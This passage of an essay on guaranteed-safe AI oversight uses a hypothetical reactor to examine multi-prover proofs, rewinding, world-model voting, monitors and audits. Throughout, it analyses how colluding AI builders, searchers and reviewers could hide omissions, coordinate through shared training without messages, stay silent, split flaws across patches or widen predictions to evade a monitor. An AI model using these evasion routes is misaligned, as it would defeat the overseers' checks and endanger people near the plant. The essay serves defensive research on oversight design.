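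Isolation helps by preventing the provers from adjusting each answer to fit all the questions so far, as a single prover can. Two provers that cannot see each other's questions have to answer as if they had written out one enormous proof in advance, and the referee can compare their answers at a few random places. These theorems assume the provers have unlimited computing power, so they describe what isolation makes possible in principle, not what AI models can prove today.

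The power of a proof system with several provers depends on how isolation is defined. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, discusses provers that satisfy a weaker condition called no-signalling, which requires only that each prover's answers, taken alone, reveal nothing about the other's question. In the colouring game, imagine that the first prover always gives two different colours at random, and the second prover's colour somehow always matches. Each prover's answers look random whatever the other was asked, but together they pass every round on every graph. Isolated provers cannot do this. Gutoski explains that, for two provers that each answer one question, replacing isolation with no-signalling reduces the power of the system from NEXP to PSPACE.

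Confirming that two components are isolated requires inspecting the connections between them as well as monitoring their outputs. An engineer could study each component's answers separately and find no trace of the other's questions, even though the two are communicating.

Provers gain nothing from sharing random numbers, but sharing entangled particles lets them coordinate their answers without communicating, in ways that break some otherwise sound protocols. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* that the protocol of Alikhani and colleagues is vulnerable to such attacks. Their own version resists them and took 0.22 seconds on a graph of the same size, with the provers 300 metres apart. They estimate that the earlier team's proposed quantum-resistant version would have needed about 10,000 years.

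Entanglement can also help the referee. Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved in 2020 that a referee questioning entangled provers can verify that a program eventually stops, however long it runs. None of this matters much for AI models on ordinary computers, which share no entangled particles.

### Experiments with trained models

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) tested whether neural networks can learn to play these roles. Its two-prover protocol gives each prover a separate channel to the referee but the same training objective, so the provers have a common interest in misleading the referee.

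The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each are the same graph drawn differently. The referee learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly with one prover, but with two it did no better than without help. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple one-prover method that is harder to learn when a second prover is present.

The second task was closer to what a pipeline does. The referee, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether a Python program met a plain-language description, with help from the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The one-prover and two-prover protocols did best, improving accuracy by around 11% over a referee trained alone.

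Isolation seemed to help more in the worst cases. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times, and the two-prover protocol had the fewest cases where the referee was wrong every time. But a change in the training method greatly improved the accuracy of the referee working alone, and made a different protocol, in which two provers argue opposite sides, do particularly well on the worst cases. The advantage of isolated provers may therefore depend on how developers train the models. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

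One reason is that the referee is itself a neural network. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory treats the referee as an algorithm that performs every check exactly. In the colouring game, a referee that overlooks one mismatch in ten at random would need only about 11% more rounds. But if a prover can persuade the referee to ignore mismatches, no number of rounds is enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has language models question one another without special training, accordingly states that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to its method.

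The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether multi-prover techniques can improve a newer AI oversight protocol, in which one model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true.

### Rewinding one model

A referee that controls the prover's computer may not need a second prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving a snapshot of an AI model's state, asking a question, then restoring the snapshot and asking another. In the colouring game, the referee would ask the model to colour both ends of an edge, restore it, and then ask about one end. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it is in the same position as an isolated second prover. The paper proves that a referee can run any multi-prover proof this way with the same probability of error.

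The method fails if the model can write to any storage outside the snapshot, such as a service that it shares with other components.

Guan and colleagues also deal with a gap between the classical theorems and real oversight. Those theorems cover tasks with a complete mathematical description, and their proofs generally stop working if the task includes questions to a black box, such as a human expert or a large database. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a single untrusted prover can still convince a referee in two special cases. In one, the black box has a simple algebraic structure. In the other, the task is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

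Robustness helps because it means a false result requires many false answers. If at least 30% of the answers must be false, the chance that 76 random checks all miss them is about two in a trillion.

Guan and colleagues combined robustness with rewinding and tested the result on a vote over 67 million answers from an image classifier. The referee needed only about 80 of them and took an eighth of the time of a direct count, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count. They acknowledge that for a plain vote the referee could have sampled the answers without any prover, and that they assumed restoring a snapshot took no resources. With a large AI model, each restoration would require copying a lot of data.

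The reactor's guarantee is not robust in this sense. A single missing reaction can make a safe schedule unsafe, so a referee that samples a few facts about the chemistry will probably miss the one that matters.

### Which pipeline tasks fit

Multi-prover proofs need private random questions and answers that the referee can check against each other. Some of the pipeline's tasks allow both.

| Task | What the referee can ask | What agreement shows |
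|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem whose proof is too long to read | Random spot checks on an encoded version of the proof | The theorem is almost certainly true |
| Copying constants from the plant's drawings | Two isolated models for the same randomly chosen value | Both read the drawing in the same way |
| Predicting temperatures | Two separately built world models for the same random state | The builders made similar assumptions |
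| Looking for omissions | Whether anything is missing, which is the same question every time | Nothing, if both reviewers stay silent |

The theorem is the best fit. A solver might show that no combination of pump and valve failures breaks the reactor's specification, but its proof could be exponentially longer than the statement. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that lets a referee check such proofs without reading them. The proof is encoded as polynomials, and the referee asks for their values at random points. This works because two different polynomials seldom agree. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2, so a point chosen at random from a million values has at most a two in a million chance of failing to tell them apart.

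On problems with up to 250 variables, the referee was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, but the provers needed about 150 times as much computing as an ordinary solver. Part of the protocol also relies on a prover that does not adapt to earlier questions. Czerner and colleagues consider such protocols unsuitable where security is needed, because the referee cannot check whether provers are independent or have no memory. An ordinary proof checker does not rely on isolation, so the reactor's engineers should use one whenever it can read the whole certificate.

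Questioning isolated reviewers works worst for omissions, because an omission need not contradict anything. The colouring game catches liars because the graph has no valid colouring, so any colouring they prepare must give both ends of some edge the same colour. A world model that omits the side reaction can be consistent even though the reaction occurs in the plant's reactor. Two isolated reviewers could answer thousands of random questions about that model and never disagree.

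This difference also determines how much common training matters. In the colouring game it does no harm, because the theorem holds even if the provers agree on everything in advance. Two copies of one model work as well as two unrelated models, provided that they cannot communicate during a round. In a search for omissions, colluders need only an agreement made in advance, and models that share their training may behave as if they had one. They may also share blind spots, which isolation does not correct.

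Common training can replace the builder's 40-bit message. Two systems that each pick one of a trillion places at random will pick the same place about once in a trillion tries. But if the builder and searcher are copies of one model and would pick the same place one time in ten, the builder could hide its gap in the place it picks, and the searcher would have a 10% chance of finding it without a message.

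For a wide gap such as the missing side reaction, the colluders don't need to exchange messages. An honest searcher will find the gap while trying to raise output. A colluding reviewer finds it by reading the world model, as its job requires, and then reports nothing. Engineers cannot block either step without preventing honest components from doing their work.

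## Protecting the world model and the specification

A proof checker handles only symbols, so it cannot detect that the world model omits the side reaction above 390 K. Only evidence from the real chemicals can reveal the omission. The checker also cannot settle whether 400 K is the right limit, or whether warm waste water that kills fish downstream should count as harm.

Auxiliary checkers and people have to answer those questions, and the auxiliary checkers are AI models that might collude.

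### Five world models and a vote

One defence is to require that a schedule be safe in several world models at once. Suppose five AIs each build a world model of the reactor without seeing the others' work, and each has a 10% chance of missing the side reaction. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

If there is also a 2% chance that a shared problem, such as a gap in the published chemistry, makes all five builders miss the reaction, the total chance that they all miss it rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁵, or about 2%. With three builders it would be 2.1%, so the fourth and fifth add almost no protection against honest mistakes. They still help against collusion, because the coalition has to recruit each extra builder.

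Requiring unanimity also blocks some safe schedules. If each of the five world models wrongly rejects 2% of safe schedules, independently of the others, at least one model will reject 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵), which is about 35 days of lost schedules a year. A more lenient voting rule would block fewer safe schedules but make both mistakes and collusion more dangerous.

| Schedule passes if it is safe in | Safe schedules rejected | All builders honest: side reaction gets through | Builders who must collude |
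|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6% | Once in 100,000 | 5 |
| At least four | 0.38% | Once in about 2,200 | 4 |
| At least three | 0.008% | Once in about 120 | 3 |

The middle columns assume independence, and the last column assumes that honest builders never miss the reaction. If they miss it 10% of the time, smaller coalitions could also succeed.

| Colluding builders | Success if all five models must pass | Success under majority voting |
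|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |

A single colluder under majority voting does better than three colluders under unanimity. Unanimity also protects well against narrow gaps. A gap that affects one schedule in a trillion is useless to the colluders unless all five models have it in the same place, so they have to agree on where to put it as well as on the plan.

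The drawback is that any builder can stop the plant by writing a model in which no schedule is safe. At the reactor, stopping reduces output. The rule would be a poor one for an aircraft in flight, where refusing every action is itself dangerous.

Researchers in reinforcement learning use a version of unanimity. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of world models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. A builder has less influence in this method because the data help decide which models are included. But the method needs a lot of data and does not scale to large, general environments.

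### Credal sets

Dalrymple's plan calls for many more than five possibilities. Its world model returns a credal set, a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. If one distribution gives a 30% chance of overheating and another gives a chance near zero, an even mixture gives about 15%. A mixture is never worse than its worst member, so including mixtures doesn't make the test stricter for a single prediction.

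The set becomes stricter when it applies separately at each step, because the modelled world can then follow one distribution in the morning and another in the afternoon. Suppose one builder thinks an impurity might warm the vessel by 5 K before noon, and another thinks fouled pipes might warm it by 5 K after noon. A schedule that aims for 392 K peaks at 397 K in either model, but the combined set also includes a world with both problems, where it peaks at 402 K.

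Dalrymple hopes that for any harmful plan, some model in a large enough set will predict the harm, so that the plan fails in the worst case and gets no certificate. The set must also exclude enough far-fetched possibilities for useful plans to pass, and doing both is much of the difficulty.

Combining models cannot supply chemistry that all of them lack, but builders can include an allowance for unexplained heat. Suppose the world model allows for up to 1 K of unexplained warming per hour whenever the vessel is above 390 K. A vessel held at 392 K from 13:30 to midnight could then reach 402.5 K, so the dangerous schedule gets no certificate.

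A six-hour hold would still pass verification because its worst case in the model is 398 K, but the real vessel exceeds the 400 K limit after 4.8 hours. By then the side reaction is adding 3.3 K an hour, and only an allowance that large would be sure to cover it. That allowance would limit any hold at 392 K to 2.4 hours. The builders have to choose the allowance without knowing about the reaction.

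### Whether a world model can be good enough

Critics doubt that anyone can make such choices well for the systems that matter most. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbol systems, and that any formal description of the physical world will be a rough approximation. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers formally verified properties of its onboard software. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

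Dickson thinks biological threats are far harder. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

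Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right if the true figure is 20. A guarantee needs a sound over-approximation, which is a model that allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for much that could not.

Ammann would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse any sequence whose virus might be able to enter a cell. This requires modelling only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. Ammann accepts that the test would also block some helpful gene therapies.

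That answers the demand for a simulated body, but it does so partly by narrowing the specification. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A test for whether a virus can enter cells unaided would not cover that.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the broader objection. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens by the right amount. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. And every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world; a world model at least makes them explicit.

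The argument from dangerous AI is the least convincing of these. An AI system's knowledge may be stored in its weights in a form that nobody can read, so an auditor could not use it. Causing harm can also take less knowledge than preventing it. For example, an arsonist does not need a model of the whole plant. The point about explicit assumptions is good, but it shows only that other approaches share the problem.

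Ammann also cites a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. A crude model can be useful when occasional misses are acceptable, as in table tennis, but the reactor's specification allows only one failure in a million days.

The two sides disagree less about scope than their titles suggest. Ammann thinks the approach suits well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology when the plan is meant for AI systems that could exploit it.

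Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one of them. But if the reactor's operator might open any valve at any time, probably no schedule is safe. Another commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be sound without becoming so broad that nothing can be proved safe. Engineers can fit the reactor with interlocks that limit what the operator can do, then prove safety for everything the interlocks permit. They can also fall back on 388 K, where the chemistry is familiar. A plant has such options because people designed it to be controllable. The equivalent for an AI system that talks to the public is much less clear.

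### Counterexamples that anyone can check

The plant should reward reviewers for concrete counterexamples, which others can verify, and not for opinions.

| Flaw | Counterexample | How the plant confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is too weak | A temperature record that satisfies the statement but breaks the approved limit | A short program checks both |
| The world model omits something | Conditions under which a measurement falls outside the model's predictions | A laboratory takes the measurement |
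| The specification permits harm | A predicted outcome that meets the specification but that people would reject | A program checks the specification, and people judge the harm |

For the side reaction, a reviewer could claim that an insulated sample at 395 K will warm up on its own. The world model predicts that it will not, and a laboratory test can show which is correct.

The laboratory does not have to trust the reviewer, so the plant can accept counterexamples from anyone, including rival developers and AI models it suspects of colluding. To hide a flaw, a coalition then has to silence everyone who might find it.

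Open invitations to submit counterexamples attract guesses, which a deposit can discourage. Suppose a test costs £2,000, a confirmed counterexample earns £50,000, and the sender of a failed one forfeits a deposit that covers the test. Submitting a counterexample is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of being right (2,000/52,000). This threshold is low enough to encourage submissions that will probably fail, and the plant loses no money on those that do.

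Using several world models makes counterexamples easier to find. If only one of the five includes the side reaction, its forecast for a vessel set to 392 K is 5.6 K higher than the others' after four hours. A program can search for large disagreements like this, and the laboratory can then test which forecast is right. The search misses anything that all five models omit, because the omission produces no disagreement.

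Delgrange suggests training a language model to write world models by reinforcing successful verifications and penalising counterexamples from the verifier. In a guaranteed-safe pipeline, this could teach the language model to write worlds in which safety is easy to prove. The language model should instead be rewarded for matching measurements of the real chemicals, because it cannot increase its reward by leaving out a reaction that the laboratory observes.

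A failure to produce counterexamples is weak evidence. A colluding reviewer can keep quiet, a laboratory sample may lack an impurity present in the plant, and nobody wants to test the most dangerous conditions at full scale.

### Watching the plant

Running the plant eventually tests the world model. A fixed program can compare each thermometer reading with the model's prediction and hand control to the backup controller if the two differ by too much. The program uses no AI model, so it cannot collude with the AI components.

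Engineers must choose how large a difference triggers the alarm. Suppose the thermometer takes one reading a minute, with independent, normally distributed errors of about 0.1 K. An alarm set at 0.3 K above the prediction would detect the side reaction after about 25 minutes, but it would also give about two false alarms a day. An alarm set at 0.5 K would take 40 minutes and give about one false alarm every six or seven years. The slower alarm is the better choice because it still leaves more than four hours before the vessel reaches 400 K.

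A colluding builder might try to evade the monitor by predicting a range so wide that no reading falls outside it. This fails if the proof has to hold for the same range, because the dangerous schedule can't be certified under a model that allows the vessel to drift from 392 K to 400 K. The monitor's range must therefore never be wider than the proof's.

The builder can also choose a harm that the sensors do not measure. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's internal state can be enough to predict rewards but lack a variable that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. For instance, temperature readings at the vessel wall may match the predictions perfectly while a hot spot forms in the middle.

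Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that depends less on long predictions. An advanced controller runs the plant, with a conservative controller as backup. The system repeatedly checks whether the backup could still return the plant to safety a couple of steps ahead, and switches to the backup if it couldn't. The system therefore doesn't need a proof that the advanced controller will be safe all day.

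Suppose the conservative controller can rescue the vessel from any temperature below 396 K. At 396 K the side reaction adds 2 K an hour, so a model that omits it is wrong by less than 0.07 K over two one-minute steps. A safety margin of 0.1 K covers that error, though the same omission would ruin a forecast for the whole day.

The figure of 396 K also comes from a world model. Suppose full coolant flow would cool the vessel by 10 K an hour if there were no side reaction, which is easily enough to offset the 2 K an hour of heating from the reaction. If the reaction were 20 times as fast, it would heat the vessel faster than the coolant could cool it at any temperature above 391.5 K. The coolant could then no longer stop the temperature from rising once the schedule brought the vessel to 392 K, and an alarm two minutes later would come too late.

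Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system in their self-driving car example its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and a smaller specification to maintain. For the reactor, different people should build the main and backup world models, because someone who builds both can omit the reaction from both.

Keeping the plant out of untested conditions is safer still. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts a clear path because its data don't include the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The reactor's engineers could treat everything above 390 K the same way and extend the limit in supervised steps of half a kelvin. At 390.5 K, even the fast version of the reaction would trigger the alarm after about six minutes, when the vessel reached 391 K and full coolant flow could still cool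 it.

The pipeline's guarantee is conditional on the world model being correct, and the monitor tests whether it is. The commenter who dismissed over-approximations thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection would be fair if the guarantee were about the world directly.

### What people can audit

Ammann's 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme relies on people to audit the specifications and assumptions. Its tools should surface edge cases, show where each choice in a model came from, and draw out unwritten knowledge, such as an operator's experience of which valve sticks.

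Auditing a whole world model takes a long time. If a model has 200,000 lines and a careful engineer reads 100 lines an hour, one reading takes 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and reading five models takes five years. Reading 500 changed lines a week takes only five hours, so it makes sense to audit changes. Dalrymple has suggested dividing models into patches small enough for one expert to understand. But a colluding builder could spread a flaw over several patches that each look harmless, so auditors still need to examine the whole model from time to time.

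Omissions are harder to audit than errors because there is no line to read. Engineers can make them easier to audit by requiring the builder to declare what it leaves out. If the vessel contains 40 compounds, the builder could state for each of the 780 pairs whether the two react below 400 K and on what evidence. A chemist can then question a false "no reaction" entry, and a laboratory can test it. At ten minutes a pair, the whole list takes 130 hours. The method scales poorly to larger groups, since 40 compounds form 9,880 groups of three.

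If an AI model chooses which entries the chemists see, it can hide the false one, so the chemists should also pick some entries at random. If they check a fresh random tenth of the list at each audit, a false entry has a 10% chance of being checked in any one audit and an 88% chance of being checked at least once in 20 audits. This helps expose a dishonest builder, but it may come too late to prevent the first accident.

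Dalrymple has himself raised another objection, that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Part of his answer is that laws also draw formal lines around things that are definitely bad, and have helped to reduce them. A specification can also be much simpler than a full account of what people value. For example, you don't need to understand music to be confident that it will not damage your hearing if it stays below 80 decibels.

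Simple limits can fail under strong optimisation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. A limit on the vessel's average temperature could fail this way. The auditors need to ask both whether a specification sounds sensible and what the most productive schedule it permits would look like.

Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The searcher could then only give the one correct answer or decline, so it could not choose a schedule to suit a colluding builder. The reactor's specification might ask for the most productive safe schedule, with a fixed rule for ties.

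This also means that if the builder makes a schedule in its gap look like the most productive one, an honest searcher has to choose it, so the builder no longer needs a colluding searcher. However, auditors can compute the same schedule in advance and examine it. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work has provably unique solutions. That fraction may be small, but Ammann notes that limiting the number of acceptable solutions would give some of the same protection.

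Auditors also have to check that the certificate describes the actual plant. Dickson points out that a proof about a machine does not show that a particular machine matches the proof's description, and expects continuous, intensive inspections to be necessary. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can tie a certificate to a controller, but an inspector still has to notice if someone has replaced a coolant valve with a smaller one.

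Some choices are not technical. A chemist can say how likely a schedule is to overheat the vessel, but not whether the people who live nearby find one chance in a million acceptable. Ammann's thesis includes research on how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks, including when they disagree or are unsure of their preferences.

### Bounding harm across theories

When each of five world models has a veto, a far-fetched model counts as much as a well-supported one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead takes into account how well the evidence supports each theory of the world. It assumes that one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm can go wrong if the correct theory is in the minority. To get a guarantee, one should exclude the theories that the data have made implausible,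 then use the highest estimate of harm among the rest.

Their main rule ranks theories by posterior probability (how probable each is given the data). It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The rule then takes the highest estimate of harm that any remaining theory gives. The table applies the rule to the schedule at 392 K.

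| World model | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Chance of reaching 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 1 in 100 million |
| B | 25% | 33% | 1 in 100 million |
| C | 15% | 17% | 1 in 100 million |
| D | 8% | 8.2% | 1 in 100 million |
| E, with the side reaction | 2% | 2% | 90% |

With α at 0.01, model E stays in, the estimate is 90%, and the plant rejects the schedule. With α at 0.05, E drops out and the schedule passes easily. A plain average gives 1.8%, which would also fail the limit of one in a million, so a poorly chosen α can be less cautious than averaging.

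The theorem guarantees that the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times that theory's prior probability, meaning its probability before any data. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 20% and the acceptable δ is one in a million. Then α must be below 0.0000002, and a theory with a posterior probability of one in five million can block a schedule. If none of the theories includes the side reaction, the true theory has a prior of zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

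Bengio and colleagues used a simple game to test how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. The agent chooses among ten actions, up to 25 times, and learns about their rewards as it goes. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. As in the reactor example, the actions with the highest rewards are the dangerous ones. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent received little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like averaging. This supports the worry that worst-case reasoning may rule out every useful action, at least when the agent knows little about its world.

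They also list unsolved problems, including how to limit overcaution and how to keep the agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. The second problem is another instance of the searcher's pressure on the world model. *AI and World Models* (2026) considers certifying an AI application once, when engineers build it, instead of at every run, but notes that this proof would also depend on a world model.

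*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2024 work, aims to remove an AI model's motive to hide harm. It proposes training the model only to predict, and never letting the effects of its answers influence its training. A guardrail uses the model to estimate how much a proposed output would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding the output. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer, which can trigger a safe fallback. An auxiliary checker trained this way would have no incentive to get the reactor's schedule passed or rejected.

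The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among those that training could produce, and nothing in the training favours them. The paper proves that the chance of ending up with one is small, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are.

The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, or harms that just a few wrong answers can cause, and the reactor is exposed to both. If the side reaction is missing from the published chemistry, an honest predictor may report that 392 K is safe, and that one report could be enough to let the schedule run.
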